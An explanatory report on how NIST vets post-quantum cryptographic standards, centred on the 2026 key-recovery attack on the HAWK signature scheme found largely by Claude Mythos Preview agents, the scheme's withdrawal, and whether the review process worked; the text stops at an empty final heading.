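# What the HAWK break by Claude Mythos Preview teaches about vetting cryptographic standards and replacing them

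## What are post-quantum standards, and how are they chosen?

Post-quantum cryptography is designed to resist attack by both ordinary computers and large quantum computers. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) decides which post-quantum methods become federal standards, and much of the world's software industry follows its choices. NIST chooses standards through public competitions that run for years, in which cryptographers submit designs and try to break one another's. HAWK, a digital signature scheme, had reached the third round of one such competition by July 2026, when the AI company Anthropic published an attack on it found largely by its model Claude Mythos Preview. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

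### Signatures and shared keys

Digital signatures are one of the two main uses of public-key cryptography online. A signature scheme lets the holder of a secret key mark data so that anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it. When someone opens a bank's website, the bank's server signs part of the opening exchange and the browser checks that signature, so nobody without the bank's secret key can pose as the bank.

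Key establishment lets two parties agree on a shared secret key over an open network. For example, before two phones exchange private messages, they send each other public values. Each phone combines the values it receives with its own secret to compute the same key, which an eavesdropper who copied every public value cannot work out. The phones then encrypt their messages with a symmetric cipher, usually the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Symmetric ciphers are a faster kind of algorithm that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt.

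### What a quantum computer would change

Most public-key cryptography today relies on one of two problems being hard to solve. In RSA, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who recovers the primes can compute the secret key. In elliptic-curve cryptography, the key holder adds a public point on a curve to itself a secret number of times and publishes the result, and an attacker has to find that number. Ordinary computers cannot solve either problem at the key sizes in use.

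In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could efficiently factor large numbers and compute discrete logarithms. Both problems reduce to finding a period, the interval at which a function's outputs repeat. A quantum computer can run the function on a combination of many inputs at once, then apply a transform in which the wrong periods cancel out and the right one remains. The work grows so slowly with key length that longer keys are not a practical defense. Existing quantum computers are far too small to do this for the keys in use today.

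Encrypted data is at risk even before a large quantum computer exists. An attacker can record traffic today, including the public values from the key establishment, and store it until a quantum computer can recover the shared key. Specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Pogorelec (2026), in *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*, gives medical records and government secrets as examples of data at risk, since both must stay confidential for many years. Dustin Moody, the mathematician who heads NIST's post-quantum project, presents the same problem as a timeline in his slides. Suppose an organisation needs *x* years to replace its cryptography, and its data must stay secret for another *y* years. If a large quantum computer arrives in fewer than *x* + *y* years, an attacker can read some of that data too early. Past transitions took 10 to 20 years, so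 a hospital might need 10 years to migrate. If its data must then stay secret for another 15 years, some of that data is at risk if a large quantum computer arrives within the next 25 years.

Signatures have no such backlog, because a forger needs the quantum computer while somebody still accepts the old key. A browser, for example, checks the bank's signature when it connects, and a forgery made ten years later cannot alter that connection. This leaves more time to replace signatures, though less in a car or satellite whose chips hold a fixed verification key for decades. US policy partly reflects this difference in urgency. Pogorelec reports that the most sensitive federal systems must adopt quantum-resistant key establishment by the end of 2030, five years before the general federal target.

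### Trust without proof

Nobody has proved a practical public-key scheme secure outright. Such a proof would have to rule out every possible fast algorithm for the underlying problem, and mathematicians do not know how to do that. Designers can often prove instead that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve some older and better-studied problem. NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)*, the rules for judging submissions, makes such proofs optional and notes that they generally rest on unproven assumptions.

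The remaining confidence comes from years of failed attempts by capable people to break the problem. This is why the criteria favour simple schemes over complex ones, and schemes based on established research over designs that are entirely new or that their designers have repeatedly patched. It is also why a new kind of attacker matters, since whether a scheme goes ten years without a break depends on who was trying to break it as well as on the scheme itself.

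The criteria define precisely what counts as a break. An attacker who has seen valid signatures on up to 2<sup>64</sup> messages of their choice must still be unable to produce a valid signature on any new message. For encryption, an attacker who has seen the decryptions of up to 2<sup>64</sup> ciphertexts of their choice must still learn nothing about the contents of another one. An attack can therefore break a scheme without revealing its secret key. Key recovery is more serious, because an attacker who computes the secret key, or an equivalent one, from public information can then sign anything.

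Several of the schemes in this report are based on lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and these schemes use lattices with hundreds of dimensions. Finding a grid point close to a given target off the grid is easy in two dimensions but, as far as anyone knows, extremely hard in several hundred. The same grid can be described in many ways. The secret key describes it with short arrows between neighbouring points, which make close points easy to find, while the public key uses long, skewed arrows that are little help. In the lattice scheme FN-DSA, the message determines a target position and the signature is a lattice point close to it, as Ray Perlner explains in *FIPS 206 Status Update*. Anyone can check that the point is on the grid and near the target, but only the holder of the short arrows can readily find such a point.

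### How cryptographers count the cost of an attack

Cryptographers express the work an attack takes as a power of two. If the best known attack on a scheme needs 2<sup>64</sup> operations, the scheme has "64 bits of security". Each extra bit doubles the work, so ten extra bits multiply it by about a thousand. On a rough scale for ordinary computers by the cryptographer Samuel Jaques (2024), 56 bits is far too easy to break, 64 is probably too easy, and 128 or more seems safe.

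A processor that performs a billion operations a second would need about 585 years for 2<sup>64</sup> operations, but a million such processors would finish in roughly five hours. The same million would need about ten million billion years for 2<sup>128</sup>. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) puts key recovery against HAWK-256, the smallest version of HAWK, at 2<sup>38</sup> operations. The earlier estimate was 2<sup>64</sup>, which is 26 bits higher, or about 67 million times as many operations.

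Exact bit counts for post-quantum schemes would suggest more knowledge than anyone has. Someone may discover new quantum algorithms, and nobody knows how fast, how large or how expensive future quantum computers will be. NIST therefore sorts schemes into five broad categories, each with a familiar algorithm as its yardstick. To qualify for category 1, a scheme must be at least as hard to break as it is to find an AES-128 key by trying all the possibilities. Categories 2 and 4 use a different yardstick, the search for a collision, meaning two inputs to which a hash function gives the same output. (A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint.)

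| Category | A break must cost at least as much as | Published estimate, classical gates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Key search on AES-128 | 2<sup>143</sup> |
| 2 | Collision search on SHA3-256 | 2<sup>146</sup> |
| 3 | Key search on AES-192 | 2<sup>207</sup> |
| 4 | Collision search on SHA3-384 | 2<sup>210</sup> |
| 5 | Key search on AES-256 | 2<sup>272</sup> |

A gate is one elementary logical operation in a circuit. AES-128 has 2<sup>128</sup> possible keys, and the figure in the table is higher because testing each key takes around 2<sup>15</sup> gates, or about 33,000.

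Quantum computers help less against AES than against RSA. Grover's algorithm, the relevant quantum attack on AES, needs only about the square root of the number of trials in a classical search, but it has to run them one after another. An attacker with limited time must split the search among many machines, which loses much of the advantage. In its original call for proposals, NIST estimated that a quantum attack on AES-128 would take 2<sup>170</sup> gates divided by the longest sequence of steps the attacker can run. If that sequence is 2<sup>40</sup> steps, about what the quantum computers envisaged at the time could run in a year, the attack would take 2<sup>130</sup> gates.

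In August 2020, Perlner of NIST's team used the price of bitcoin-mining hardware to estimate what the category 1 figure of 2<sup>143</sup> operations would cost. *Update on category 1 security* (Perlner, 2020) put it at about 2<sup>64</sup> dollars, over a hundred thousand times the world's yearly economic output. The operations would use as much energy as solar panels covering the Earth could collect in 500 years. Even so, Perlner put such an attack only six to ten orders of magnitude beyond the means of a nation state. The security margin is this gap between the computation the best known attack needs and the amount at which an attack would become practical. An improvement of 20 to 33 bits in the best known attack would eliminate it.

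Deciding which category a lattice scheme belongs in takes judgement as well as arithmetic. When designers asked which of their parameter sets (fixed choices of sizes for a scheme) met category 1, Perlner answered that NIST did not yet know. The best attacks on lattices need enormous amounts of memory, and a gate count leaves out the work of fetching data from it. Perlner suggested that an attack below 2<sup>143</sup> gates might not disqualify a scheme if the attack needed, say, more than 2<sup>100</sup> bits of memory. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein objected in the same thread that after four years NIST still had no clear and stable definition of its measures. The categories are useful for comparing schemes but much weaker as a guarantee of any one scheme's security.

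### From open call to final standard

That exchange took place on pqc-forum, a public mailing list central to the process, where NIST staff, designers and critics discuss the candidates. NIST begins with an open call that sets requirements and a deadline. Teams from anywhere may submit a full specification and working code. NIST's *Call for Proposals* (2022) says NIST will post every "complete and proper" package online, after which teams may change their designs only at set times. Everyone else can then try to break the designs. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* page has a comment link beside each candidate, and comments from pqc-forum subscribers also go to the whole list.

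At the end of each round, NIST drops some candidates, explains its choices in a report and lets the remaining teams revise their submissions for the next round. After choosing a winner, NIST writes a draft standard, takes public comments and publishes the final text as a Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS).

The first competition opened in December 2016. After three rounds, NIST picked one scheme for key establishment and three for signatures in July 2022. In August 2024, seven years and eight months after the competition opened, NIST announced the first three final standards and urged administrators to begin moving to them as soon as possible (NIST, 2024). Some candidates failed during the process, including SIKE, which an attack broke on a laptop in about an hour.

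| Scheme | Standard | Job | Mathematical basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM | FIPS 203 | Key establishment | Lattices | Final, August 2024 |
| ML-DSA | FIPS 204 | Signatures | Lattices | Final, August 2024 |
| SLH-DSA | FIPS 205 | Signatures | Hash functions | Final, August 2024 |
| FN-DSA | FIPS 206 (planned) | Signatures | Lattices | No public draft as of August 2026 |
| HQC | Not yet issued | Key establishment | Error-correcting codes | Chosen March 2025 |

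NIST chose HQC as a backup in case ML-KEM fails. HQC's security rests on the difficulty of removing deliberate errors from coded data, so a break of lattice cryptography would not necessarily affect it. NIST's *Publications* page dates the report on HQC's selection to 11 March 2025.

FN-DSA, submitted to NIST as Falcon, has been slower to arrive than NIST expected. Its signatures are small, but signing uses floating-point arithmetic, the rounded arithmetic computers ordinarily use for decimals, which is awkward to implement safely. In September 2025 Perlner described the draft as "basically written, awaiting approval". Eleven months later the software company wolfSSL noted in *wolfCrypt Now Supports Native Falcon anticipating FN-DSA Standardization* that NIST had still not published the draft. Thomas Prest (2026) also still called FN-DSA a future standard in *Falcon without floating-point*.

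Cryptanalysis, the search for weaknesses in the algorithms, continues after a standard is final. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that Anthropic published four papers on lattices on 30 November 2026. One describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but the attacks require so many computing resources that they pose no immediate threat. The other three support the security of lattice schemes.

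### The search for more signatures

By 2022 NIST had chosen three signature schemes. Two of them relied on structured lattices, which are grids with an extra algebraic regularity that keeps the keys short. An attacker might also be able to exploit that regularity, so a single discovery could weaken both schemes. The third scheme, SLH-DSA, uses hash functions and would not be affected, but NIST considered it too slow for some uses and wanted a backup that avoided structured lattices and performed better.

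Size was another reason. Andrew Regenscheid (2026) of NIST notes that signatures take 2,420 bytes in the smallest version of ML-DSA, compared with 384 bytes in a common size of RSA. Regenscheid warns that the larger signatures could cause problems where bandwidth is scarce, as in satellite navigation and messages between vehicles. SLH-DSA signatures are larger still, at 7,856 bytes or more.

NIST issued the new call in September 2022. It allowed lattice schemes, but any built on structured lattices would have to perform much better than ML-DSA and FN-DSA in relevant applications and also offer substantial security properties (NIST, 2022). NIST accepted 40 submissions in July 2023 and narrowed them to 14 in October 2024 (NIST, *Workshops and Timeline*, 2022). On 14 May 2026, after another 18 months of study, it named the nine that would advance to the third round (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance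 to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). Any scheme eventually chosen would join the existing signature standards without replacing them, according to the second-round report by Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2026).

The nine fall into five families:

- **Multivariate:** MAYO, QR-UOV, SNOVA and UOV depend on the difficulty of solving many quadratic equations in many unknowns.
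- **MPC-in-the-head:** in MQOM and SDitH the signer proves knowledge of the solution to a hard puzzle without revealing it, by simulating a joint computation among several imaginary parties.
- **Symmetric:** FAEST builds a similar proof around a secret AES key.
- **Isogeny:** SQIsign uses maps between elliptic curves, in a way that Shor's algorithm does not break.
- **Lattice:** HAWK relies on the difficulty of finding the rotation that turns one lattice into another.

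The candidates are less varied than their number suggests, because all four multivariate schemes derive from one idea, the "oil and vinegar" construction that UOV is named after. HAWK was the only lattice scheme to meet the higher bar. NIST expected the third round to last about two years, with a conference in mid-2027, and invited the teams to submit revised specifications. HAWK's withdrawal ten weeks into the round left eight candidates, none of them lattice-based.

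## What did Claude Mythos Preview find in HAWK, and why was the scheme withdrawn?

HAWK reached the third round because it was small, fast and easy to run on cheap hardware. In HAWK-512, the version aimed at NIST's category 1, a signature takes 555 bytes, less than a quarter the size of a signature in the smallest version of ML-DSA. *HAWK* (Bos, Bronchain and colleagues, 2025), the design team's specification, gives a signing time of about 85,000 clock cycles on a desktop processor, or under 30 microseconds at three billion cycles a second. A device with keys loaded at the factory needs only 6 kibibytes of memory to sign and verify, so HAWK would have suited very small embedded chips.

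HAWK also avoids the floating-point arithmetic that FN-DSA needs. NIST cited this and HAWK's strong performance as reasons for advancing it. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, recalls that many people saw HAWK as a successor to Falcon, the scheme behind FN-DSA. Engineers had also begun work on hardware to speed up HAWK, as described in *Post-Quantum HAWK Signature Acceleration with RISC-V-Based Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Shrivastava and Banerjee, 2026).

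### A young hard problem

In exchange for this efficiency, HAWK relied on a security assumption with a short history. HAWK disguises the simplest lattice, the grid of points with whole-number coordinates. An attacker has to work out how the disguised grid matches the original, which cryptographers call the lattice isomorphism problem. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* compares it to recognising one shape from two different viewpoints. Anyone with HAWK's public key can measure the distance between any two grid points, but signing requires short vectors that only the secret key provides.

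Bos and colleagues listed this problem's novelty as one of HAWK's limitations. They gave a similar warning about a separate problem, whose assumed difficulty underlies HAWK's resistance to forgery. The team had already had to repair that one. In 2024 other researchers found a symmetry that solved its original version, and the team redefined the problem to exclude that solution. Saarinen, a cryptographer at Tampere University in Finland, observes that HAWK's proofs became more rigorous over the years while the basis for its concrete security became less clean. When NIST advanced the scheme in May 2026, it asked for more analysis of the lattice isomorphism problem in the number system that HAWK uses.

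### The unused symmetry

A symmetry of a lattice is a movement that maps the lattice onto itself, as a quarter turn does to a square grid. Cryptographers knew some symmetries of HAWK's disguised lattice, but these did little to help an attacker recover keys. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved that an attacker who knew any other symmetry could recover keys by solving a problem in at most half as many dimensions. The work required by the best lattice attacks grows exponentially with the dimension, so halving the dimension reduces the work to roughly its square root, which halves the number of security bits.

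Nobody had a way to find such a symmetry from a HAWK public key, and van Gent and Pulles said their result did not affect HAWK at the time (The Hacker News, 2026). Claude Mythos Preview found a way to do it. Anthropic announced the discovery as a previously unexploited symmetry, which makes the approach van Gent and Pulles had described possible.

The attack still takes exponential time, so each increase in key size multiplies the attacker's work, and large keys remain infeasible to break. A polynomial-time attack, like Shor's on RSA, would have been far worse because longer keys would add little protection.

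### What the numbers mean

*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, by Straznickas and Weis, gives two sets of new estimates for the versions of HAWK its team had proposed for use. One set follows from a mathematical proof. The other is lower and uses the HAWK team's own methods for predicting how lattice attacks perform in practice.

| Version | Intended level | Cost required at that level | Earlier estimate | Proven upper limit now | Practical estimate now |
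|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | Category 1 | 2<sup>143</sup> | 2<sup>150</sup> | 2<sup>108</sup> | about 2<sup>81</sup> |
| HAWK-1024 | Category 5 | 2<sup>272</sup> | 2<sup>288</sup> | 2<sup>182</sup> | about 2<sup>147</sup> |

Anthropic also gave the proven figures in its post to NIST's forum. They put HAWK-512 at least 35 bits below the requirement for category 1, the level it was designed for, so an attacker needs at most one 34-billionth of the required work. HAWK-1024 was designed for category 5 but falls 90 bits short, and it also misses category 3, which requires 2<sup>207</sup>.

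A scheme can miss its security category and still be far from breakable. At 2<sup>108</sup> operations, a million processors that each performed a billion operations a second would need about ten billion years to recover a HAWK-512 key. At the practical estimate of 2<sup>81</sup>, the same machines would need only about 75 years. The 75-year figure ignores the difficulty of supplying enough memory, and Straznickas and Weis did not attempt an attack on HAWK-512. But 81 bits is well short of the 128 bits that seem safe on Jaques's scale. Anthropic's statement that the larger keys remain impractical to attack is correct, but the margin for HAWK-512 is much thinner than the proven figure suggests.

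Bos and colleagues published HAWK-256 as a challenge for cryptanalysts, not for use. They set its security at "around 64 bits" so that an attack would be within reach. Anthropic did recover keys for this version. Its program was run on two public keys made with the HAWK team's official software, and every attempt succeeded. The Hacker News reports an expected running time of about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. The program finds a secret key equivalent to the original, rather than the original itself. It then signs a message with that key and confirms that HAWK's reference software accepts the signature.

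The widely repeated figures for HAWK-256, a fall from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, imply that the new attack takes 67 million times less work, which is on the high side. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) points out that this pair appears in Anthropic's blog post but not in the paper. The 64 matches the designers' rounded security level, while the 38 comes from a rule of thumb that leaves out many smaller parts of the work. Applying that rule to both the old and new attacks gives a fall from 2<sup>62</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, or about 17 million times less work. A more detailed count of gates gives a fall from 2<sup>74</sup> to 2<sup>52</sup>, or about 4 million times less.

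The demonstration run also suggests that 2<sup>38</sup> understates the actual effort. One core doing a billion operations a second would finish 2<sup>38</sup> operations in less than five minutes. The run took about 355 core-hours, or around 2<sup>50</sup> operations at the same speed, which is much closer to the detailed count.

### Why "half the key strength"?

Anthropic summarised the result as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. That is close to the practical estimates, which fall from 150 to 81 bits for HAWK-512 and from 288 to 147 bits for HAWK-1024. It overstates the reduction in the proven figures, under which HAWK-512 keeps 72% of its bits and HAWK-1024 keeps 63%.

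The total work in a lattice attack depends on how hard a smaller problem is and how many times the attacker must solve it. The smaller problem is to find the shortest arrow in a lattice of some fixed dimension. The new attack nearly halves that dimension, from 452 to 257 for HAWK-512 and from 940 to 513 for HAWK-1024, but it may have to solve the problem many more times. For HAWK-512, the designers had cautiously assumed 512 times, whereas the new proof allows for as many as four million. Straznickas and Weis expect a real attack to need far less work than their proof allows.

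Halving a scheme's strength in bits cuts an attacker's work by far more than half. Losing half of 150 bits, for example, would reduce the work to about 1/2<sup>75</sup> of the original. HAWK would need keys about twice as long to regain its former security, which is what mattered for its future as a standard.

### Sixty hours and several agents

Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for the model. Several copies of Mythos Preview worked together in an isolated computing environment with access to mathematical software and published papers. They first reviewed the literature at length, then turned to mathematical reasoning and experiments.

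The key idea came from an exchange between two of these agents. Both began investigating it, but one rejected it as infeasible. The other found a way to make it work, and after more messages they agreed they had an effective attack. They then built a program to test the attack from start to finish.

The person supervising the agents had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattice cryptography. Anthropic says the supervisor mostly managed the project, for example by advising the agents on how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use for checks. Straznickas and Weis likewise describe their own contribution as mainly directing, organising and verifying the AI's work.

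This account of the process comes from Anthropic alone. The company released code for checking the HAWK attack, but it published a record of the model's reasoning only for a companion result on a shortened version of AES. Saarinen, who also used AI models to study HAWK that summer, complains that OpenAI and Anthropic try to make research sound as if it takes a single prompt. His own project took perhaps a few hundred prompts over 48 hours. Anthropic acknowledged occasional human guidance on HAWK, so it is fair to call the search mostly autonomous, with light supervision.

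The attack relies on earlier work, including an algorithm by Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, and 2025 work by Daniël van Gent and Pulles that supplied the direction. Ducas argues that the last step is often easier than finding the right direction, because researchers by then know where they want to go. Van Gent told Leiden University that in hindsight only one modest step was missing. Saarinen agrees that the HAWK team already knew most of the ingredients.

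These judgements are probably right that the step was modest, though that is easier to say in hindsight. Van Gent and Pulles had published their result in 2025, and specialists with every reason to look for the missing symmetry had not found it. Mythos Preview completed this earlier work by searching thoroughly enough to find the symmetry, which its supervisor could not have pointed out.

### From private warning to withdrawal

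Anthropic sent the attack to the HAWK team in June 2026, and they coordinated the public announcement. Thomas Pornin and the rest of the team reviewed the work before publication. Straznickas and Weis especially thank the team for helping them credit earlier researchers properly, which they say is harder when an AI has assisted with the work.

Weis announced the result on pqc-forum on 28 July. Within about five hours Daniel Apon, a former NIST cryptographer who now directs cryptography at the defence company Anduril, replied that the result had held up when he checked it independently. The HAWK team withdrew the scheme the next morning, about 17 hours after the announcement according to the Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026), which works for a security vendor. That interval is a poor measure of how fast cryptographers can judge such an attack, because the people best placed to judge this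 one had been studying it for weeks.

The team confirmed that the attack roughly halves the block size, which is the dimension of the smaller problem an attacker has to solve. The straightforward remedies were to double the parameters or to build the scheme from larger blocks of the same mathematical structure, but the team explained that these would make HAWK uncompetitive.

If HAWK-512 is too weak for category 1, the next version up is HAWK-1024, whose practical estimate of 2<sup>147</sup> is just above the required 2<sup>143</sup>. A public key and signature together take 1,579 bytes in HAWK-512 and 3,661 bytes in HAWK-1024. The larger total is about the same as for the smallest version of ML-DSA, as someone on the forum had already pointed out. HAWK would still have signed quickly, but it would no longer have been smaller than ML-DSA, which was already a standard and rested on better-studied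 problems. That would have made it hard for HAWK to meet NIST's higher bar for structured-lattice schemes.

Changing the underlying number system might have preserved more of the design. Straznickas and Weis identify some systems where their attack fails, but they estimate that a weaker related attack would still reduce security. The rebuilt scheme would also have needed new analysis in the middle of the third round.

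The HAWK team itself chose to withdraw the scheme, according to NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page. Ducas told Leiden University that the designers had knowingly pushed for maximum efficiency and had gone "one step too far" compared with the standardised methods. He thought HAWK was not completely broken and that people could still use it securely, but not efficiently enough for it to compete. He plans to continue research on the underlying idea without the pressure of a standards competition.

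### What the attack did not touch

HAWK is a signature scheme, not an encryption scheme, so some coverage was wrong to report that AI had broken post-quantum encryption. No bank, browser or government system depended on HAWK or needed a patch, because it was still a candidate.

The result does not carry over to other lattice schemes either. The attack depends on how HAWK derives its public key from its secret key, and Straznickas and Weis explain in their paper why it does not transfer to Falcon. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are based on different lattice problems, which involve equations with small errors or short solutions instead of a disguised grid. The finding therefore gives no direct reason to doubt them, though it does not rule out other attacks.

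The weakness is in HAWK's mathematics, so every correct implementation has it, and no software update could remove it without changing the scheme's specification. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* also corrects the opposite mistake, which was to dismiss the finding as an implementation flaw.

### Other attacks on HAWK in 2026

HAWK faced several challenges in the months around the announcement, and not every claim against it was correct. A paper earlier in the year claimed to break HAWK, ML-KEM, Falcon and another lattice scheme, NTRU. According to *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU*, Apon and the cryptographer Thomas Espitau had each confirmed fatal flaws in that paper by 25 May.

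A valid but narrower result came in June. The HAWK specification claimed protections beyond ordinary resistance to forgery, called BUFF properties, which matter when an attacker can choose the public key. One of them ties each signature to a single message, so that a dishonest signer cannot later claim to have signed something else. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) showed that HAWK's verification software accepts malformed public keys under which one trivial signature is valid for practically any message. This breaks three of the BUFF properties, but it does not expose the secret key of anyone who generated their keys honestly. An extra check during verification would block the malformed keys Dao used, though Dao does not claim that it would restore all the protections.

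Four days after Dao submitted that paper, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) posted a more alarming one, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, to the same public archive. It described a method that would recover HAWK keys in polynomial time if four plausible but unproven assumptions held. They said they had not tested the assumptions and did not claim to have broken HAWK. Saarinen then used two AI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to turn much of the method into working code within two days. The crucial step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials at a toy size and in none of 51 at twice that size.

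There were too few trials to settle the matter alone, but the experiments helped to locate a faulty assumption about how often the method would succeed. On 30 June, Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm appears to take longer than polynomial time. In July, *HAWK "Guessing Game" is not Polynomial-Time* (Saarinen, 2026) gave the full analysis, including a computer-checked argument that the method cannot run in polynomial time under stated assumptions. AI had helped to defend HAWK about a month before the attack that ended its candidacy became public.

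In the forum discussion of Anthropic's attack, Hengyi Luo disclosed a separate attack on HAWK and said that GPT-5.6 had produced it with minimal human guidance. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* reports that the draft describing the attack, dated 17 July, is anonymous, so the link to GPT-5.6 depends on Luo's post. The attack uses different mathematics from Anthropic's and is weaker, reducing the dimension of the lattice problem by about a quarter rather than by half. The HAWK team was still checking it when that account appeared.

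Two human researchers, Mureau and Pellet-Mary (2026), reached a similar point that week. The public archive received their paper, *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk*, on 30 July, only two days after the announcement, so they had probably begun the work before it. Their method also reduces the dimension, by about a quarter. For HAWK-512 it needs lattices of at most 385 dimensions, compared with 513 in the best earlier proof and 257 in Anthropic's attack.

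Cong Ling, a co-author of the flawed June paper, told the forum the same day that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis", citing his own group's experience. Ducas drew a more modest conclusion from that week's events, saying that three or four earlier attacks by other researchers had come very close and this time one succeeded. The 385 dimensions in Mureau and Pellet-Mary's result are fewer than the 452 on which the designers based their estimate for HAWK-512, so that estimate would probably have come under review even if Anthropic had published nothing.

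## Did the review process work, or did it fail?

HAWK's withdrawal supports the view that NIST's competition worked, because NIST publishes candidates so that people can find flaws before anyone depends on them. It also supports the view that the competition nearly failed, because two rounds of expert review missed a weakness that an AI model found in 60 hours. The disagreement is about how close HAWK came to approval and whether people would have found the flaw in time.

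### The case that it worked

Anthropic described its results as "cryptography research working as intended" and called the HAWK attack an expected outcome of a process meant to find weaknesses before deployment. Writing for the security company Entrust, Wetmore (2026) said in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that the evaluation "worked exactly as intended". Ellen Boehm, a senior vice president at Keyfactor, made the same point in CyberScoop's *Here’s what Anthropic found when it turned Mythos loose on encryption algorithms*. The Qtonic Quantum Research Team agreed that the process exists to eliminate candidates before deployment.

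Anthropic sells access to its models, and the HAWK result advertises what they can do. Entrust and Keyfactor sell tools for managing keys and certificates, and Qtonic sells assessments of its customers' cryptography. Those three would lose business if customers decided that post-quantum standards were unsettled and delayed their migrations. These commercial interests are a reason to check the companies' argument, but they don't make it wrong. Ars Technica's *Mythos attack on 3rd-round PQC algorithm candidate puts it out of commission* (2026), a news report not tied to any such product, also described the third round as designed to catch this kind of flaw.

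The strongest evidence that the process worked is that NIST had already identified where HAWK might be weak. When it advanced HAWK in May 2026, it wrote that "a primary challenge" for HAWK and SQIsign would be a fuller understanding of their relatively novel security assumptions. The attack on HAWK's assumption became public ten weeks later. The competition had also supplied much of what an attacker needed, including a full specification, official software for checking a recovered key and a deliberately weak version to practise on. When the designers learned of the attack, they checked it and withdrew HAWK, and no user had to replace anything.

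But finding the attack before deployment is a very low bar. The process would have met it even if Anthropic had found the attack a week before NIST published a final HAWK standard. A fairer test is how much time remained, and how likely someone else was to find the flaw in that time.

### How close was HAWK to becoming a standard?

HAWK was still years from approval. NIST expected the third round to last until about May 2028. In the first competition, 25 months passed between the choice of winners and the first final standards. At that pace, a HAWK standard would have appeared in mid-2030, about four years after the attack.

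HAWK might also have needed another round. In the forum thread following NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), the cryptographer John Preuß Mattsson took NIST's remarks about the novel assumptions to mean that NIST was mainly considering the MPC-in-the-head schemes for approval without a fourth round.

Even so, HAWK was a serious contender, one of the last nine candidates from an original field that Encryption Consulting puts at 50. The day after Anthropic's announcement, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote on the blog Cryptography Engineering that HAWK had "a real chance at standardization".

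Other researchers were already getting close. Mureau and Pellet-Mary's smaller reduction reached the public archive that same week. Cong Ling's group had presented a related algorithm at the Eurocrypt 2026 conference, and Ling thought it might also make HAWK's keys easier to recover. But in a forum post that Saarinen reproduces, Ling wrote that AI had "outpaced" the group twice, first by finding a better attack and then by helping others to refute the group's June paper. Ling concluded that humans make mistakes and are slower than AI.

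HAWK also had a small security margin. The designers estimated that HAWK-512 was only seven bits above the category 1 requirement, so an attack more than 128 times faster than the best known one would have pushed it below that level. The round had two years left and several groups were studying HAWK, so they would probably have found such an attack before NIST made its choice. It is less certain that they would have found one large enough to make the designers withdraw HAWK.

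Comparing two years of review with 60 hours of AI work is also misleading. Anthropic's figure of two years is too short, since HAWK spent 34 months in the first two rounds, but for most of that time a crucial result was missing. A journal accepted van Gent and Pulles's paper, which showed what an extra symmetry would do, only in June 2025, a year before the HAWK team received Anthropic's attack. People therefore had about a year to take the last step, and the model started from work they had published.

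The 60 hours and the 34 months also measure different things. Several AI agents worked on the problem for 60 hours, whereas the 34 months are calendar time, during which an unknown number of people worked on HAWK alongside other research. Nobody has published an estimate of how many hours people spent looking for the missing symmetry, and it may have been very few.

### Why did people miss it?

HAWK's lattice is a disguised grid with many symmetries. Swapping any two coordinates of the undisguised grid, or reversing the sign of one, maps it onto itself. In HAWK-512 the grid has 1,024 dimensions and so has 2<sup>1024</sup> × 1024! symmetries, where 1024! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 1,024. The disguise hides almost all of them. According to van Gent and Pulles's account of the known symmetries, anyone with the public key could compute only 2,048.

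Van Gent and Pulles did not settle whether an attacker could find one of the hidden symmetries. They noted that cryptographers believed this was hard without first solving the lattice problem that protects the key. They also treated their theorem as evidence for that belief, reasoning that if an extra symmetry makes HAWK's problem much easier, and HAWK's problem is hard, then finding the symmetry must be hard too.

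This reasoning holds only if HAWK's problem is as hard as its designers thought, which was itself under review. Van Gent and Pulles saw this gap and added that the problem might "just as well" be easier than people assumed, as it turned out to be. But their abstract said that the work did not affect HAWK's security and gave confidence in a recent repair to one of its assumptions. A cryptographer choosing what to work on next could easily have read the paper as good news for HAWK.

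The specialists best placed to pursue the paper's idea had ample opportunity to hear about it. According to NIST's record of the talk, Pulles presented the paper at the agency's post-quantum conference on 26 September 2025, ten months before Anthropic's announcement.

Habit may also have played a part. HAWK's number system has several symmetries, and the best known is complex conjugation, which reverses the sign of a number's imaginary part. Straznickas and Weis found that earlier work on this family of lattice problems used only that one. An influential 2002 paper by Craig Gentry and Michael Szydlo proposed extending its method only for complex conjugation. Anthropic's attack used another symmetry, which Saarinen describes as well known.

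Green similarly concluded that the attack as a whole needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of tools that cryptographers already had. Green found this particularly concerning because AI models are well suited to such work. Reviewers seem to have missed the attack for lack of time and attention, which more reviewers could have supplied. They could hardly be blamed if it had required a deep new idea.

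### How many people were looking?

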